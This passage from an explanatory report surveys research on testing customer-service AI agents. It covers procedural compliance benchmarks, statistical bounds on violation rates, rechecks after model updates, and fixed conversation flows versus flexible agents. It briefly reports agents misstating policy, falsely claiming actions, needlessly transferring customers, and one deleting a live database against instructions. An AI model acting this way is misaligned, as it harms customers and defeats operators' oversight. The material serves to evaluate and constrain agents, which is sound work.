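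Graders of this kind find many violations among apparent successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to grade three agents on τ-bench and found violations in 27 to 78% of the reported successes. Some agents, for example, had misstated the airline's or the shop's policy. GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents, passed 79% of its retail runs and all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks. Once the researchers discarded the successes with violations, no agent passed all four attempts at more than 24% of tasks. A few successes were accidents caused by the simulated customer's odd behavior. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a different grader found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench.

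The most detailed results come from CXBench, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026. Its 120 tasks are split evenly across six regulated fields. In one banking task, a cash machine has paid out $60 but debited $100. Under the US rule Regulation E, if a bank wants written confirmation of an error reported orally, it must tell the customer so and give an address to send it to. An agent that files the right dispute but leaves out this notice reaches the correct outcome without following the required process.

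The researchers turned such obligations into 53 rule cards, each describing the required behavior and the evidence a transcript should contain. Code verifies details such as the order of events, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, uses a checklist for the rest. A run passes on process only if it passes every coded rule and every checklist item, however minor.

Seven models attempted each task once, for 840 runs in all. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69.3%), but both the outcome and the process were right in only 116 (13.8%).

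| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

In banking, the agents nearly always filed the right request but hardly ever followed the whole procedure. Scoring the procedure also revealed differences between models with equal outcome scores. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both got the outcome right in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 got both the outcome and the procedure right in 21.7%, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek. With only 120 runs per model, many such gaps could be due to chance, and only 6 of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly. None of the seven models is a current frontier model, so newer agents may do better.

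The 13.8% depends heavily on the judge. Of the 466 runs that passed only on outcome, the judge alone failed 329, the coded rules alone failed 38, and both failed 99. Without the judge, 445 of the 840 runs (53%) would have counted as full successes.

One expert graded 120 transcripts from GPT-5.4 mini and agreed with the judge on 88.3% of them. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes, so the judge was more often too lenient than too strict. This suggests that most of the 329 failures are real. But the researchers had used the same transcripts to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on other models' conversations. When they replaced the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the runs, 92.2% of the process verdicts stayed the same, and the share of runs that passed on both counts rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

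A process failure in CXBench isn't necessarily a breach of the law. In 47 of the 466 runs, the agent broke a rule that requires it to read a summary of the insurance policy before checking whether the caller may report a claim. That order comes from a typical insurer's workflow, and the regulations don't explicitly require it. The shop's tests would also mix legal duties with its own rules, and it would make sense to report the two separately.

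### Whether it matters who submits

In CXBench's default mode, the model can only draft an action, and the runtime submits the draft after the customer confirms it. Yu and colleagues compared this with a mode where the model has the tools to submit actions itself. GPT-5.4 got both the outcome and the process right in 20.8% of tasks when the runtime submitted, and in 0.8% when the model did.

The grader had a rule against the model submitting anything, which the model-controlled mode requires it to do, so that result isn't strong evidence for withholding the tools. When the researchers left out the checks on submission, the model-controlled mode scored 18.3%. It was still 2.5 points behind, but that gap could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 10 points worse to 5 points better.

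For this comparison, the researchers rescored recorded conversations without rerunning the agent or the simulated customer. They say both modes used the same 120 recordings, which is hard to reconcile with the different outcome rates they report (64.2% and 67.5%). The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a model with a submission tool would behave in new conversations.

The small gap is consistent with what tool permissions can control. Withholding the submission tool prevents unconfirmed submissions, but it doesn't make the agent read out a notice, check who may file a claim or avoid promising a result. GPT-5.4 failed 85 of the 120 tasks in both modes, even with the submission checks left out. The study of blocked actions that Dantas and colleagues describe is also consistent with this limit, though they caution that it is a single study and needs replication.

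A flow can enforce some of these other requirements. The shop could deliver a notice as a literal message at a fixed step, or open a transition only after a required check succeeds. CXBench didn't test agents with steps like these, so it doesn't show how much they would raise the 13.8%.

### Tests derived from a written manual

Writing such tests by hand is slow, and a company's procedures may run to dozens of pages. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, describe a way to generate tests from a manual and a list of tools:

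1. Software splits the manual into linked passages and picks a few that belong together.
2. A language model invents a specific situation that these passages cover.
3. The model writes checks for that situation, such as which tool calls must happen, which must not, and in what order.
4. Separately, the model describes the same passages as a set of rules that state when each tool may run and what changes when it does.
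5. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the rules disagree.
6. The model repairs whichever side seems wrong, for up to five rounds. People can review the cases that remain unresolved.

In one example, an employee asks for a monitor that the warehouse has in stock. The manual requires the agent to take it from stock, so one check forbids calling create_purchase_order. If the model had left out that check, the solver could have found a sequence that orders a new monitor and passes the remaining checks but breaks the rules from step 4.

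The researchers generated 703 test cases in six fields, from manuals of up to 16,644 words, and kept 285. They read every case that passed the automatic comparison and removed a few with practical faults, such as a check that demanded one exact phrase. Because GPT-5.4 wrote both the checks and the rules, the main danger is that both contain the same misreading of the manual, in which case the solver would find no disagreement between them. The researchers found no such case.

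Six models then went through the 285 cases five times each, and none reached very high compliance. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a call that the agent should have made but didn't. A flow can at least stop an agent from continuing without such a call, as the shop's flow does in the identify step.

MANTRA grades only tool calls. An agent that made all the right calls but promised a customer a voucher that doesn't exist would pass, so the shop would still need a judge to check what the agent says.

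### What a clean result means

Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations and finds no violations. If the true rate of violations is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean result in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 conversations, that is about 1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 1%, which would still allow about 100 violations a day at 10,000 calls a day.

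| Clean conversations | Upper limit on the true rate | Violations a day at 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 conversations can't show that. A limit of 1% is probably good enough for a clumsy apology, but it isn't for a refund that nobody agreed to. That is a reason to prevent such refunds in code where possible.

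Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarizing such trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. Graders can miss violations too, and if a grader catches only a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(nd). CXBench's judge caught 83 of the 93 runs that the expert marked as failures, or 89%. If a judge caught the same share of violations and found none in 300 conversations, the limit would be about 1.1%.

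Repeated tests raise the limit much more. Suppose the shop runs 30 situations ten times each, for 300 conversations. In the worst case, the agent always handles a given situation the same way, so the repeats add no information and the limit is close to 10%.

The limit also applies only to callers like those in the test. In Sikaroudi's airline experiment, the standard agent with Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the confirmation rule in 50 tasks with agreeable customers, so the formula gives a limit of about 6%. With customers who pushed back, it broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, or 23%. More tests with agreeable customers would have lowered the calculated limit without revealing the problem.

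Differences between groups of customers can stay hidden in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for the second group. A phone agent also needs spoken tests, because typed ones leave out misheard names and interruptions.

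### After a model update

The static proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds after a model update. The 300 clean conversations came from one version of one model, so they give no upper bound on how often the next version will break a rule, even if the flow, the prompt and the tools stay the same.

Updates can change a model's behavior in small ways that affect the code around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Claude on the same programming tasks and found changes in output format, including explanations added to replies that should have contained only code. It also reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect that the provider changed something without announcing it, but the study was small and manual, so ordinary randomness could also explain the difference.

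*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important tests and rerunning it whenever the model, the provider or the prompt changes. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of tests for each update, as well as a measure of how much has changed:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a test request, and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, refusing or handing over to a person. The shop can use D to decide which conversations to read. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes. D doesn't capture changes within one type of outcome. If the old version refunded the kettle and the new one refunds the toaster, both count as refunds.

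Randomness also affects D. If an agent transfers a particular customer in 10% of runs and gives a refund in the rest, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time. The shop should therefore compare the old version with itself first, and treat only a larger difference as a sign of change. It should also keep the same simulated customer and judge throughout the comparison, since a new model in either role could shift the results.

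*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model changes, until it passes validation again. A shop can avoid the interruption by running the old version while it tests the new one, if the supplier still offers the old version. Otherwise, the shop can either suspend the agent during testing or run the new version before testing is finished, relying only on the proved limits.

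## What fixed flows cost in flexibility

The shop's proved limits hold whatever a customer says, but they don't help a customer who wants something that the flow has no step for. The objection to fixed flows has three premises:

1. People change their minds, ask for two things at once and raise matters nobody planned for.
2. A flow covers only the situations its authors foresaw.
3. A model free to choose its own path would have helped the people whom the flow fails.

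If all three hold, every flow costs some customers help they could have had.

### How far the premises hold

Shi and colleagues list three ways customers leave a procedure: they switch to a different request or cancel, they skip ahead or jump back, and they answer a question with something irrelevant. On the phone, speech recognition adds errors. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), which deals with debt-collection calls, attributes breakdowns in deployed voice systems both to mistranscribed speech and to turns the designers didn't anticipate.

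The second premise holds even when a language model generates the dialogue. In *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), people talked with a voice agent about their daily routines. They found the conversation natural, but one participant repeatedly told the agent they didn't need help and complained that it still "insists on giving a time." When people objected, the agent tended to loop. The researchers attribute this to the narrow task structure, since the agent's speech was fluent. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that agents that can re-plan suit customers who correct their details or change their decisions.

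The third premise is the weakest, because models without a fixed flow also struggle when people change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks, giving each task once as a single complete request and once as a conversation. In the conversation, a simulated user reached the same request over many turns, revising some requirements and withdrawing others. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks from the single request and 18.4% in the hardest version of the conversation. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. Conversations of the same length without changes lowered scores only a little, so the changes caused most of the loss.

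Most of these tasks involved code, mathematics, databases or summaries, and the simulated users revised their requests far more than a caller with a broken kettle would. In an earlier test with one model, scores on simple tool calls rose as the number of revisions increased, so an agent without a fixed flow might cope well with one changed detail. Keeping an explicit record of the current requirements recovered part of the lost performance, and a flow's runtime already stores values in such a record.

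### A caller who has moved

A shop's agent has just asked a caller whether to refund $34 for a kettle. The caller says, "Oh, and I've moved. Can you send the mugs I ordered to my new place?"

The conversation is at the `confirm` step, where the only tool is `transfer`. The model can transfer the caller to a colleague or repeat the question about the refund. It can also falsely tell the caller that it changed the address, but the mugs will still go to the old one. An agent without a fixed flow couldn't change the address either, because the shop has no tool for it. The flow reduces flexibility here only if the shop has a `change_address` tool that this step doesn't offer.

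A developer might add an address step, with transitions to and from find_order, propose and confirm. But if those three steps share one address step, the conversation can go from find_order through it to confirm without a draft. Giving each of the three its own copy prevents this, but each copy needs two transitions. Ten side topics handled this way would add 30 steps and 60 transitions to a flow that now has six steps and nine transitions.

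A side flow avoids the copies. The runtime saves the current step, runs the address flow and then returns to the saved step, much as Rasa's stack does. The proof that no refund skips confirm still holds, as long as the side flow can't submit a refund or change the draft. The side flow will also ask the caller for a "yes", so the agent should ask about the refund again when the conversation returns to confirm, to avoid mistaking one "yes" for the other. The side flow may also need a stricter identity check, since a thief could use an address change to redirect a parcel.

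Sometimes two tasks affect each other. In the shop tasks of τ-bench, the agent can't change an order's address after changing its items. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, handle this by having the agent ask at the start of the item flow whether the customer also needs a new address. If so, the item flow pauses until the address flow has finished. This works well, but only because a developer knew about the conflict. Side flows let customers combine tasks freely, but developers still have to foresee which combinations cause trouble.

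Returning to an earlier step works well when a customer changes their mind about the refund itself. If the caller decides that the toaster is the real problem, the conversation can go back to the propose step, and code can delete the kettle draft at the same time. The deletion matters because a model can keep relying on conclusions it drew from a requirement the user has since withdrawn, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

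Transferring the customer to a person is the only fix that covers situations nobody foresaw. It takes staff time and makes the customer wait, and agents can overuse it, as Concordat's did with some customers who pushed back.

### Declared rules without a fixed order

Genie, the Stanford system, does not prescribe an order of steps. For each task, a developer writes a worksheet that lists the values the agent needs, when it needs them, and what to do once it has them. The shop's refund worksheet might require an order, a reason, an amount and a confirmation. An address-change worksheet might require an order, a new address and a confirmation.

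At any turn, the customer can supply a value, change one or start another task. The model translates the message into updates to the worksheets, and then the runtime works out what the agent should do:

1. Answer any question the customer asked, or ask for details that the question left out.
2. Ask the customer to confirm new values that need it.
3. Run any actions attached to newly filled values.
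4. Run the main action of any worksheet that is complete.
5. Ask for the first value that is still missing.

When the caller mentions the mugs, the model opens an address worksheet. The refund worksheet keeps its values and lacks only the confirmation, so there is no earlier step to return to. The developer still controls the conditions on each action, such as a confirmation field that blocks the refund until the customer has explicitly confirmed every value. A reviewer would check these conditions instead of tracing conversation paths, though the model still interprets the customer's reply.

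In the user study by Joshi and colleagues, Genie agents completed 92% of restaurant bookings, 80% of support tickets and 80% of course enrollments. GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary tool calling completed 55%, 0% and 10%, respectively. Each figure comes from only about ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. The study had no agent with a fixed order of steps, so it can't show whether customers benefit from being able to take the steps in any order.

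In 14% of the parsing errors made by Genie's support-ticket agent, the model updated an existing worksheet when it should have started a new one. For the caller who has moved, a similar error in the shop could attach the new address to the kettle order. In another 21%, the user refused to give required information and the agent couldn't continue, so a required field can block a customer just as a fixed step can.

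### Looser and tighter control compared

Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent, a compromise between fixed flows and free choice. The model has the whole procedure in its prompt and chooses each action, but each tool has a list of tools that must run first. Some controllers warn the model about actions that aren't available yet, and others reject those actions.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini play customers who strayed from the procedure, while GPT-4 Turbo judged whether they got what they wanted. On the researchers' own tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, FlowAgent succeeded in 32.0% of these sessions, compared with 18.2% for the best agent that had only a prompt. With Qwen2-72B, the figures were 30.2% and 17.1%. Some control evidently helped with unexpected requests, but FlowAgent's success rate with GPT-4o was still less than half the 67.7% it achieved in ordinary sessions. The researchers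 did not test a rigid flow, so it is unknown how much worse one would have done.

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, went further and fixed the entire path in code. The model only fills in bounded steps, such as choosing a restaurant. They tested this on TravelPlanner, where each task is a single written request for an itinerary, so no traveler interrupts. With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.6% of the plans met every requirement. The rate was 18.0% for ATLAS, a team of model-driven agents that was the best of the freer systems.

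Enforcing the rules in code improved the plans beyond what adding them to the prompt achieved. On 100 tasks where the rival systems' prompts included the same rules as the code, ATLAS scored 24.5 and the coded version scored 37.2, with partial credit allowed.

The advantage came from common-sense rules written into the program, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The coded version did slightly worse than ATLAS on requirements specific to each traveler, such as a budget or a type of food. It met all of these requirements in 38.9% of its plans, compared with 42.0% for ATLAS. This is the result to expect if the flexibility objection is right. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper counts only 11 common-sense violations in 1,000 plans but also reports that 46% of plans broke at least one such rule.

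*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves the agent free but gives it a guide. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model locates every open request in a graph of the company's policy and tells the agent the next required step. If a caller wants a refund and an address change, each request has its own record and its own position in the graph. After each customer message, the runtime blocks the agent's first premature attempt to change the database but lets a repeated attempt through. Kang and colleagues call the system an aid and "not a guarantee".

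With GPT 5.4 in both roles, the guide raised the average chance of passing a τ²-bench task on all four attempts from 42% to 62%. The rate rose from 19% to 61% on the phone company's tasks, which involve long troubleshooting sequences, and from 46% to 62% on the airline's, but only from 60% to 61% on the shop's. Putting the same graph in the agent's prompt, with no guide, helped much less with the phone company's tasks and made the shop's results worse.

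*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares different strengths of control. A simulated user directs a purchasing project over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order, canceling one and mentioning finished ones again. The agent has to carry out each valid request exactly once. Qwen3-235B, answering without extended reasoning, succeeded in 38% of ten-step projects when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised that to 55%, and an explicit instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. When code also refused invalid actions, the agent succeeded in 98%. The code let steps run in any order once their prerequisites were done, so strict control didn't require a fixed order.

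Enforcement did require the system to understand the request. A model matched each message to a step, and the software based its instruction to the agent on that match. The code that refused actions checked only whether a step was allowed at that point, not whether the customer had asked for it. When the researchers reworded the requests, the version with enforcement fell from 100% to 78% on a set of 64 projects, while agents with only the conversation or the checklist showed no significant change. The agent might therefore tell a customer who words a request unusually that a job is already done when it isn't.

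These tests, along with the one by Wu and colleagues, give some idea of whether the benefit of control shrinks as models improve:

| Test | Model | Looser | Tighter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, shop | Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| | GPT-4o | 68% | 83% | 14 |
| Shi and colleagues, straying customers | Qwen2-72B | 17% | 30% | 13 |
| | GPT-4o | 18% | 32% | 14 |
| Qiu and colleagues, travel plans | GPT-5.2 | 16% | 34% | 19 |
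| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 36% | 18 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Kang and colleagues, airline | GPT 5.4 | 46% | 62% | 16 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 68% | 20 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, purchasing | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 38% | 98% | 60 |
| | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 80% | 95% | 15 |

The gap is mostly smaller where the looser agent already did well, partly because there was less room to improve. It doesn't depend on the model alone, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 20 points from tighter control in one test and 5 in another. Qiu and colleagues didn't run ATLAS with GPT-5.2, which probably makes the gap they report look too large. Wu and colleagues also gave their agent better search tools, so its gains can't all be attributed to the flows. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, and the gaps may well be smaller for those.

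### Whether better models make flows unnecessary

If flows exist to compensate for models that don't follow instructions, they should eventually become unnecessary, as models follow instructions better every year. Dennis and colleagues make this argument most forcefully. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude as the judge of their conversations, the agent with the whole procedure in its prompt still did significantly better than the flow-based agent in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the flow-based agent did significantly better in none.

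The paper's explanation is that a flow makes the model lose sight of the whole conversation, but its example is weak. In that example, the model treated a group's travel budget as a total, supposedly because of the flow. But the simulated customer had written "€2600 total for 4 people" before insisting that the figure was per person.

The larger limitation is that their agents didn't act on outside systems, where Dennis and colleagues concede that flows may still help. A judge that read the text found that their prompt-based agent failed in only 0.5% of technical-support conversations. In Kang and colleagues' troubleshooting tasks, software also checked the final state of the accounts and devices, and GPT 5.4 without a guide passed just 38% of single attempts. The models and tasks differ, but a judge that reads only the text can miss that the customer's phone is still broken.

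The purchasing projects are better evidence for the argument. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in all 32 using only the conversation, with reasoning switched on and the rule against repeating steps stated in its brief. A shop with similar results might reasonably doubt that a flow would add anything.

An agent that succeeds 32 times out of 32 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9%. To be 95% confident that an agent pays out more than $100 in fewer than one in a million conversations, the shop would need about three million test conversations with no such payout. Dennis and colleagues' prompt-based agent cost $0.22 per insurance conversation, and at that rate the test would cost about $660,000 for each new model. The handler's $100 limit blocks these payouts with one line of code.

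An average success rate also doesn't show which failures occur. Two agents may each succeed 98% of the time, but one fails by transferring customers needlessly and the other by refunding the wrong people. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their measures included whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts and copes with reworded instructions. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would still get a good average. They also cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

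This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify a full flow. The $100 limit is in a handler, so it would work equally well if the model chose every step itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the airline tasks, a checker that examined only attempts to change the database matched PolicyGuide at 78%. If a company's rules all concern what its tools may do, it could put those rules in the handlers and let a strong model run the conversation.

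Checks inside tool handlers can't enforce rules about the conversation itself. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can keep an agent within a procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first to violate the procedure. If the law requires a notice before the agent asks for personal details, a check in the refund handler runs too late, because the agent has already asked.

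The argument from better models is therefore most convincing for technical advice, product questions and travel ideas, where conversations branch in many directions and a person can correct most mistakes. The case for flows is strongest where the order of steps matters and mistakes are serious, as with identity checks, payments and required notices. The caller who has moved needs a model that understands the remark about the mugs and an address flow that verifies the caller's identity before redirecting the parcel.
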